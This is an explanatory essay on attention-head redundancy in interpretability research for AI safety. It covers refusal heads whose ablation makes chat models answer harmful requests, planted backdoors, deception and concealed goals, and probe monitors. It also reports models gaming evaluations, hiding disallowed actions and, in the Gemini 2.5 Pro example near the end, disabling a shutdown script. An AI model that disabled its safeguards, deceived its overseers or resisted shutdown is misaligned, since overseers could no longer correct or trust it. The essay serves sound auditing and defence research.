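Features are easier to compare across models of different sizes than attention heads are. Head 9.6 in one model has no obvious counterpart in another, but researchers can look for a feature that represents "accountant" in both. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoder circuits to compare five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

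The models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer, "accountant", takes "an", so choosing the right article requires some information about a word the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if a representation of the later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it, so being able to read the later word from the activations is not enough.

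The two smallest models always wrote "a". Performance on "an" rose through the middle sizes, and the 14B model got it right more than 80% of the time. Its circuits contained features for "accountant" that activated features for "an". Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model got right. Multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model got wrong, while boosting random features did not help. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, the effects were much weaker, so the planning features worked partly through later ones.

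Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often failed the task. When these models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active in both cases. On this task, then, the 14B model had a more reliable version of a mechanism that the 4B and 8B models also had.

Removing or boosting the features had little effect when the correct article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning matters more when a model has to depart from its default. But redundancy would produce the same result. If the model already defaults to "a", a planning feature can support that choice without being necessary for it.

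Longer-range planning was much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines of rhyming couplets and replaced the features for the expected rhyme with those for a different one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14B model's ordinary rhymes were accurate about 60% of the time. The words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so the models showed little sign of having prepared for it.

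A comparison across sizes also depends on having equally good transcoders for each model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* used one type of transcoder for the 0.6B and 14B Qwen3 models and another for the 4B and 8B, so it had to check whether the choice of transcoder explained the differences between their circuits. The replacement models matched the originals about equally well. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the 32B model's behaviour, but they had no transcoders for models larger than 14B, so they could not look for the same features in it.

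## Finding safety-relevant mechanisms when computation is backed up

Safety researchers use circuit evidence to locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, to argue that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism, and to check that a fix has removed one. Redundancy causes the fewest problems for the first use. If removing a head makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, the head matters on those prompts, even if the analyst has missed others like it.

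Claims that a mechanism is absent, or that a fix has removed it, often rest on null results, which a mechanism with backups can also produce. The value of a null result depends on how likely the test was to find the mechanism. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% chance that a model contains some mechanism, and the ablation would reveal it with probability d if it were there. Ignoring false alarms, a null result changes the chance to

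chance it is there = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

The chance falls to 9% if d is 0.9, but only to 44% if d is 0.2. Redundancy lowers d, and auditors rarely know how large d is, so they can't tell a reassuring null result from a nearly uninformative one.

Checking a fix is also difficult because training can move a function from one head to another, as Tigges and colleagues saw in Pythia-160M. An auditor who retested only the original heads could find them inactive while other heads produced the same behaviour.

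### How many heads carry refusal

Refusal is the best-studied case because researchers can easily provoke it and recognise it. They often describe it using a refusal direction, computed at one layer as

r = (average residual stream on harmful requests) − (average residual stream on harmless requests)

Arditi and others showed in 2024 that a chat model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its residual stream. Attention heads can increase or decrease the activation along that direction.

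Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, made an early attempt to rank heads by their effect on refusal. For a single request, they scored a head by how much removing it changed the model's next-token probabilities. For a dataset of harmful requests, they measured how far removing the head rotated the main directions of the model's final activations. Neither score requires the model to generate full answers, so the search took about 6 GPU-hours instead of 850. They built groups of up to five heads by removing the top-scoring head, rescoring the rest and repeating.

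In Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 1,024 heads, removing the top-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4% to 64%. Most heads had a negligible effect when removed alone. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. Removing more than about three heads made the model less likely to give harmful answers, but only because it began to write nonsense.

These results depended heavily on the type of ablation. Zhou and colleagues either made a head attend equally to all earlier tokens or shrank its output almost to zero. The table shows the rise in harmful answers on one dataset, in percentage points, when they chose heads using the whole dataset:

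| Heads removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 63 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| Output near zero | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An auditor who saw only the second row might conclude that no small group of heads matters for refusal. Each type of ablation produced its own ranking of heads, and the two top tens barely overlapped, so the rows do not compare the same heads. Zhou and colleagues suspect that redundancy leads researchers to misjudge some safety heads as unimportant. Alternatively, equal attention may overstate the effect. A head with equal attention still writes to the residual stream, and its unusual output could give later layers misleading input, which Li and Janson describe as "spoofing."

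Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored heads by what they write instead of by what happens when they are missing:

score of head h = |h's output · r| / ‖r‖

Each head's score was computed at the last token of each harmful request. Because nothing was removed, later components cannot mask a head's contribution by compensating for its loss. But the score is an absolute value, so it does not distinguish heads that promote refusal from heads that oppose it. Heads that act only through other heads also score low.

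Huang and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests. Many of the same heads scored highly across requests. Removing a moderate number of the top-scoring heads produced many more harmful answers. They highlight the top 50, which is 4.9% of the 1,024 heads in three of the models and 6.4% of the 784 in the fourth. When they removed about 200 heads, the answers became too short or incoherent to judge. One model then gave vague non-answers to 46% of requests, up from none with 50 heads removed, so a low rate of harmful answers did not mean that refusal had recovered.

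Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, let an optimiser choose the group. Their method gives each unit an on-off switch and adjusts all the switches together by gradient descent. It looks for a small circuit that can refuse, while the rest of the model keeps its general abilities but no longer refuses. The search updates its estimates as it turns units off, so it can find a backup once the main head is off. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results depended on which units the search could remove:

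| Units removed | Harmful requests answered | On a second benchmark | Change in maths score | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | −5.0 | −10.4 |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | −5.2 | −5.5 |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | −2.9 | −5.5 |

The heads-only search removed about 91 heads, yet it affected refusal less than the other searches and lowered scores more on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. Heads therefore seem to be a poor unit for isolating refusal in this model. Yu and colleagues count single output channels inside attention layers as neurons, so the neuron result does not show that refusal happens only in the MLPs.

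They also found a circuit that gave no harmful answers when it ran without the rest of the model. It contained about three heads, while the combined search had to remove 31 to eliminate refusal. Redundancy would produce this difference, because a model can refuse with one working copy of the mechanism and stops refusing only when every copy is removed. However, the circuit with fewer heads included more neurons (1.38% of the total). A stripped-down model that wrote nonsense would also give no harmful answers.

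"A few heads" can therefore mean one, 31, 50 or 91, depending on the scoring rule and on what else the experimenter removes. *Contrastive neuron attribution* has traced refusal to 0.1% of MLP neurons in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the head studies described here used much smaller models.

### Disagreement about which heads matter

The studies also differ on where the important heads are. Huang and colleagues found them mostly in the middle and upper layers. *ASGuard* (2025) reran Zhou and colleagues' method and found them scattered across early and late layers. That method tended to miss heads that mattered only for harmful requests with a particular wording. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers of a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before answering. Removing those heads reduced refusal more than removing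 random heads did.

Srivastava and Panda (2026) found in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that removing up to 20 top-ranked heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models. They ranked the heads by how much attention each paid to the system prompt, which need not match how much each contributes to refusal. Counting refusals can also hide a real effect. If a model refuses whenever an internal margin is above zero, it will still refuse after the margin drops from 5 to 1.

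*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, 2026) recommends measuring an ablation's effect with a continuous metric that is not close to its floor or ceiling. The paper also describes a coding error that can invalidate an ablation. Zeroing a slice of an attention layer's final output does not remove one head, because the layer has already mixed the heads' outputs together by then. With a correct ablation in GPT-2 small, the rankings of the 144 heads from two separate sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.974. But a repeatable ranking does not rule out redundancy, since the same backups could hide the effect of removing the same heads every time.

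Weak interventions can also produce misleading null results. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that halving or doubling the output of selected heads had weak and inconsistent effects on how often models complied with harmful requests. Completely removing top-ranked heads reduced compliance much more.

A head that writes along the refusal direction may be helping the model decline in general, not just recognise harm. Models also decline questions they can't answer, such as those about people who don't exist. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 matched sets of prompts. The refusal directions for harmful and unanswerable requests had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. A classifier trained to detect refusals of harmful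 requests was 80–86% accurate on unanswerable ones, while one trained on refusals of unanswerable requests was only 58–63% accurate on harmful ones.

### Training refusal into more heads

Huang and colleagues saw the concentration of refusal as a weakness, because disabling a small set of heads could disable the safeguard. Their remedy was to train models with head dropout. On each training step that used a harmful request, the method switched off every head with probability 0.5 and doubled the output of those that stayed on. It left all the heads on for harmless requests. The model learned from a weighted sum:

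loss = 0.2 × (loss on harmful requests, with dropout) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless requests)

Suppose dropout disables each head independently with probability 0.5 at each training step. If refusal depends on a single head, that head is disabled on half the steps. If any one of k heads can produce refusal, all of them are disabled at once with probability 0.5^k, which is about 3% for five heads. Training therefore favors the development of substitute heads.

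After this training, harmful answers rose much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. The models also became more resistant to prompts designed to get past refusal. On four types of these prompts, the original models gave harmful answers 38–100% of the time. Three of the retrained models did so at most 2% of the time, while the fourth's rate ranged from 0.67% to 21%. Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by no more than 2.5 points, and the models did not become consistently more likely to refuse harmless requests. But the retrained models were also trained on 256 additional harmful instructions, so comparing them with the originals does not isolate the effect of dropout.

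The redundancy that makes refusal sturdier also makes it harder to audit. If the heads became interchangeable, an auditor who tested them individually would find nothing, even though the safeguard works well. Head dropout isn't specific to refusal, so the same training could spread an unwanted behaviour across heads.

The slower rise in harmful answers could mean that the heads became interchangeable, or that each supplies a small, separate part of the refusal signal. Ablating a single head would have a small effect in either case. Measuring the heads' total contribution along the refusal direction would help in both cases, provided that the new heads still write along it.

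### Heads that suppress refusal

Head-level evidence was useful for studying why some reasoning models answer requests that they seem to recognise as harmful. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied it to each token as the model worked through a harmful request.

In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the values seen in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed marker that closes the reasoning before the answer begins. Since the marker is the same for every request, Yin and colleagues suspected that attention was bringing in something from earlier text. They measured how far each head's output at that point moved the classifier towards or away from refusal:

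score of head h = W · (h's output) + b

where W and b are the classifier's weights and bias. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Disabling about 3% of heads cut the share of harmful outputs to below 10%. Before any intervention, the two models in their later comparison gave harmful outputs to 31–32% of requests on one benchmark, and to 19% and 38% on another.

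Redundancy is less of a threat to this finding because it is a positive result. Yin and colleagues chose the heads by what the heads wrote in the intact model, and removing them changed the model's outputs as predicted. If other heads had fully taken over suppressing refusal, the harmful outputs would have continued. Broken text could also lower the rate of harmful outputs, but the classifier's refusal score rose after the ablation too, which is better evidence that refusal increased.

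Yin and colleagues list self-repair and possible damage to other abilities among the limits of ablation, and do not recommend it as a permanent fix. They instead retrained the models on about 700 of 40,000 safety examples, choosing those with the largest drop in predicted refusal at the end of the reasoning. Harmful outputs on the first benchmark fell to 5% in one model and 3% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full set. Training on the smaller set reduced general reasoning scores less. The selection relied on the classifier's predictions, so the repair did not require a complete list of the suppressing heads.

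### A refusal feature that acts through attention

Anthropic researchers found a less obvious form of refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model withholds the right answer without openly refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

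One explanation is that the statement of harmful intent changed which answers the model represented as correct. A test of this explanation used a feature that normally marks correct answers. The feature was weaker after the statement, but it was still stronger on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so the model usually still had the information about which option was right.

The attention heads that normally copy the right answer now often attended more to the wrong option. The problem therefore arose at or before those heads, rather than in a later layer that reversed a correct choice.

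To find the cause, Goel and colleagues used Kamath and colleagues' query-key method, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. A feature that marks the correct answer still raised the score for the right option, but a query feature they call "refuse and redirect" interacted with features for harmful content to lower scores. In ordinary text, this query feature activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. At a typical answer-selection head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs.

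A simplified example shows how this could produce near-random answers. Suppose being correct adds 3 to an option's attention score, while the harm interaction subtracts 3 from the right option's score and 0.5 from the wrong one's. Without the harm interaction, the scores are 3 and 0, and the right option gets 95% of the attention paid to the two. With it, the scores are 0 and −0.5, and the right option's share falls to 62%. A slightly stronger harm interaction would put the wrong option ahead.

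Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which supports the claim that the feature acts through attention.

Head ablation alone would probably have missed this. Removing the answer-selection heads on ordinary questions would show that they help the model answer. When the prompt states harmful intent, accuracy is already near 50%, and removing those heads would probably leave it there. An analyst could then conclude that the heads play no part in the withholding, even though it acts through them. Removing a head also deletes both the signal that favours the right answer and the one that works against it, so ablation could not show that a refusal feature was responsible.

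The feature analysis also produced a misleading null result. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently restore accuracy, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm using several features across many layers, in which case the others still perform the same function when one is suppressed. An analyst who had tried only suppression might have concluded that harm detection played no part. The learned features also failed to capture some of the relevant signal in the activations.

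### Checking a fix on planted behaviours

Researchers can test a removal method against a known target by planting a behaviour in a model. Yu and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by training them to behave differently when a prompt contained a trigger. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model refuse an ordinary request, comply with a harmful one or mislabel a news story. The triggers worked 86–100% of the time on data like that used to plant the backdoors.

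Removing 0.08–0.42% of the models' units greatly weakened all the backdoors, and general benchmark scores fell by no more than 3.3 points. The refusal trigger in Llama stopped working on the original type of data and worked only 0.4% of the time on a different dataset. The mislabelling trigger in Llama still worked 15.2% of the time on the original type of data and 30.1% on a different news dataset, so testing only on the original type of data would have overstated the success of the fix.

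A fix can also appear to succeed because it has broken the model. Yu and colleagues ran their search without the technique that keeps the switches strictly on or off during training. Judged only by the refusal backdoor in Llama, which stopped working entirely, this version would have been the best. But the model's score on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to zero, and its MMLU score fell close to the level of guessing.

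These searches started with examples of the triggered behaviour. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have them, so removing a known backdoor is little evidence that the method can show that a model contains none. A behaviour that researchers plant with brief extra training may also be easier to isolate than one that develops throughout training.

### Deception and concealed goals

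In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) provide the most direct head-level evidence on deception. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where the model could gain by misleading someone, such as selling a car with hidden defects or bluffing in a card game. They did not tell the models to deceive. At selected points in a model's reasoning, they generated 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. They classified a sentence as a point of commitment if it raised that share by more than 30 percentage points.

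They then looked for heads that supported the commitment. They compared deceptive and honest continuations of the same reasoning, ranked heads by attribution patching, and replaced the activations of the top heads with values from the honest version. Using only the card game, they chose the smallest group in each model that at least halved the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence:

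| Model | Heads in the group | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 8.3% |

Patching these heads lowered the probability by 45.5–75.4% on new card games and by 30.7–77.3% in the four other situations. Patching the same number of random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%, though the drop reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. The groups' effect therefore carries over between quite different kinds of deception.

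The effect on behaviour was smaller. Halving the probability of every token makes a 15-token sentence about 33,000 times less likely, but the model can still deceive with different wording. When Merrill and Srivastava used the same heads to steer one model towards honesty for its first 50 tokens, the share of deceptive outcomes fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this reduction as a lower bound, because the model could commit to deception again once the steering stopped. Other heads could also have produced the deception, since attribution patching can miss backups and the groups may be incomplete.

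"Deception" here means a mismatch between a model's action and the facts. In a maze task, for example, any advice that does not follow a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake. The results don't show that these heads carry an intention to deceive, let alone a lasting goal that the model hides.

Evidence on related behaviours has similar gaps. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and found a set of earlier heads that carry the opinion forward. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over a broader set of heads. *Representations in Motion* (2026) looked for heads that cause lying. It took activations from runs where a system prompt tells the model to lie and copied them into honest runs. Instructing the model to lie makes this comparison possible, but lying on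 instruction may not use the same mechanism as lying to protect a goal.

Each of these methods needs examples of the behaviour and a matched set without it. These are easy to collect for refusal but may not be for a concealed goal, because an auditor may not know what the goal is, which prompts would reveal it or what an honest version of the same run would look like. If such a goal had backups, ablating the suspected heads could leave it in place. Auditors could estimate d in the formula above by planting goals in test models and counting how often a method finds them. That estimate would be too optimistic if planted goals had fewer backups than those that arise in ordinary training.

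## Arguments over where interpretability effort should go

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into studying heads, neurons and learned features, and how much to put into simpler methods that ignore the mechanism. Redundancy is relevant to that choice, but the public argument has mostly been about whether anyone can understand a model's parts and whether doing so makes AI safer.

### The case for keeping heads in view

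The best reason to keep studying heads is that attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between tokens. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time, so an explanation made only of neurons can't show how a name from the start of a sentence reached the end of it. Heads are also part of the architecture, so two teams that examine head 9.6 of the same model are studying the same object, which isn't true of teams that use separately trained dictionaries.

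Luger and colleagues study attention heads but doubt that the single head is always the right unit of analysis. They built HeadVis to let researchers quickly form a guess about a head and check it against ordinary text. One display plots a model's heads by measured properties the user picks, because the heads at the extremes often do something recognisable.

The main objection is that heads are hard to summarise. A head combines two circuits, writes in many directions and acts across the whole text. Its behaviour on one task can also mislead. Luger and colleagues report that earlier researchers found a head that continued ordered sequences, then saw it copy, compare and produce acronyms on more general text.

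Venkatesh's counts for Qwen2.5 suggest that some large models are easier to analyse head by head than people had assumed, though much of the result may be explained by the sharing of key-value heads within each model. An analyst also can't tell from a low count whether a head has backups.

### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) defends a different unit of analysis, the neuron. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped find some of the examples that persuaded researchers to give up on neurons. The best known was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took such cases as signs of superposition and began training dictionaries to untangle them.

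Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence. The people who first studied InceptionV1's last layer could interpret almost none of its neurons. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of them are interpretable. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and took on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

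Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

The attraction of studying neurons directly is that they are part of the model itself, whereas a transcoder might compute the same output in a different way. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this approach on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

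All these language-model figures concern MLP neurons. Attention heads are also components of the network, but the evidence for neurons doesn't carry over to them because a head, unlike a neuron, can write in many directions, and what it writes depends on the rest of the text.

Neurons can be redundant even when each one is interpretable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model towards "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention "John", and the neuron's role becomes clear only from its effect on the model's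 output.

Their result is also a reason for caution about the 92.2% figure. Removing so many activations together is a stronger test than removing them one at a time, because the removed neurons can't compensate for one another. But a dormant backup neuron fires weakly in the intact model, so this procedure would remove it along with the neurons that do nothing. The remaining neurons could then reproduce the model's ordinary predictions but respond differently to damage, as an IOI circuit would without its backup heads.

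The most specific reply to Goodfire concerns scale. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep at each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
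|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the Pythia models, the share and the number of heads also change differently as models grow. A complete account of one prediction therefore gets longer in larger models, even if every neuron is easy to interpret. The 2.9% result also excludes an expert that is always active in the Goodfire model. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

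Others doubt the broader claim. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects some of the work to transfer.

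Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the intermediate view that models compress many features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, neurons could be fairly easy to interpret while heads, which move the stream's compressed contents between token positions, remained hard to interpret.

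### Less weight on complete explanations

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved effort away from explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their DeepMind team now chooses problems by how much they matter for safety and tries simple methods first. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly.

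Nanda and colleagues argue that rapid progress in AI has changed what researchers can study and what most needs studying. They also argue that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far off. They don't rule out that near-complete reverse-engineering could work with more time, though Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead.

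Their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped persuade Nanda and colleagues to turn to pragmatic interpretability. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, including months trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. They now think this taught them little, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, their prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. SAEs did help reveal things that researchers had not thought to look for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that simple probes and steering vectors beat SAEs when the concept was known in advance.

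Their main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, without needing to know which heads wrote it, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

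Anthropic changed its own emphasis a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models through their components, but now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. Lindsey adds that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide disallowed actions, so researchers need to investigate what the models were "thinking" at the time.

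None of these reasons concerns redundant heads, so neither laboratory's shift is evidence that circuit analysis failed because of redundancy. Nanda and colleagues hold work on tiny models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because its results may be quirks that don't generalise. That concern applies to the redundancy literature, because the only documented list of backup heads comes from GPT-2 small.

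The strongest objection is that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing those theories. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be right and want part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work, but they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

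Another critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability methods take extra effort yet must compete with methods that don't look inside the model. It says the methods that survive are those that do well on the metric, whether or not they produce understanding. But proxy tasks can test understanding. In one that Nanda and colleagues describe, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it.

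### Reading the state of a whole layer

Several newer methods read the residual stream at one layer without dividing it among heads. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the activation vector at an intermediate layer and returns tokens that stand for the concepts it represents. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how strongly each number in a later vector responds to a small change in each number of an earlier one. In simplified form,

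J = average over many token positions of ∂y/∂x

readout = the tokens that J·x most favours

Here x is the activation at the chosen layer and y is the later activation that the model turns into tokens. The average can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

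A natural language autoencoder also starts from an activation, but it returns ordinary text. Anthropic describes the method as training Claude to translate its thoughts into words. As in any autoencoder, a second step tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match. The text is easier to read than a list of tokens, but *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the model writing it can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which claim. A description with an invented detail could still allow a good reconstruction if the detail didn't affect the rebuilt vector.

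Neither method removes anything, so neither triggers the backups. In the earlier example, two heads each write 3 units along the "Mary" direction. A readout after both heads measures 6 units, or 3 if one head writes nothing, and the answer can be read in both cases.

Reading a direction from a model's internal state doesn't show that the state causes the behaviour, because the readout would look the same if no later component used that direction. The J-lens gives some evidence of causation, since its derivatives favour directions that change later activations on average. But that average comes from other text, so it can't show that the direction mattered on a particular prompt. Testing that requires changing the state and watching the output, and later components can compensate for the change.

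### Monitoring a deployed model

A monitor has to use little enough compute to run on every response, and it only has to predict bad behaviour, whatever the cause. A direction in the residual stream suits this best. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token, and it reads the combined output of all earlier heads, so it can keep working when one head takes over from another. The evidence for this choice is that DeepMind found probes beat SAE features for known concepts, and that Yin and colleagues' classifier tracked the collapse of refusal at the end of a model's reasoning.

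When a probe is used to monitor conversations, its false alarms matter more than the choice between heads and features. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain the behaviour, and the probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, so reviewers read about 112 conversations for each real case. A J-lens readout or a text description could help them sort the alarms. The probe also needs testing on cases unlike its training examples. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

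### Tracing the cause of one bad action

Suppose an agent deletes a log file it was told to keep. An investigator can restore the situation just before the deletion and run the model 100 times. If the model deletes the file in 80 of those runs, the investigator has a stable behaviour to explain.

To explain a model's behavior, the first places to look are its written reasoning and its prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, Nanda and colleagues read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

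If that fails, features and directions are the most useful units, because they can represent what the model was responding to. A readout might suggest that the model represented the log as evidence against itself. The investigator would then suppress that direction and run the model again. If deletions fell from 80 to 10, and suppressing random directions caused no similar fall, that would be good evidence that the direction contributed. If the count stayed at 80, another feature might have supplied the same information, so the investigator should also try strengthening the direction and suppressing related features together. Sometimes suppressing one feature is enough, as when Goel and colleagues restored most of the withheld answers by suppressing a single refusal feature.

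Attention heads become relevant at the end of an investigation, when the investigator wants to know which earlier text supplied the information and how that information reached the decision. Investigators can use path patching and query-key attribution to find this out for a particular run. A backup head that stayed inactive during that run did not contribute to the decision, so it matters only when someone tries to prevent the next deletion.

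### Certifying that a mechanism is absent

Nanda calls it a narrow aim for the field to reverse-engineer a model so fully that researchers could rule out deception. No current unit of analysis is good enough for this task. Even if only 2–4% of poles were unexplained, as in Cammarata's figures, a model with a million neurons and two million poles would have 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles. Its attention heads would still need a separate account.

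The best available approach is to test groups of components and combine the results with readouts at several layers. Testing components one at a time is the method most vulnerable to backups. After removing a suspected group, an auditor can search again for components whose effects have grown, as conditional co-ablation does, and then check whether the behaviour returns on new prompts. The evidence for this step comes mainly from the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, so it is a weak basis for certifying a frontier model.

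Auditors would also need many planted mechanisms to estimate how often the whole procedure misses something. Even if it found all 20 of 20, the auditor couldn't safely assume a true detection rate above 86%, because a procedure with that rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time. Under the earlier formula, with a 50% starting chance that the mechanism exists, a null result from such a procedure leaves a 12% chance that it does. To lower that to 1% by the same standard, the procedure would have to find about 300 planted mechanisms without a miss.
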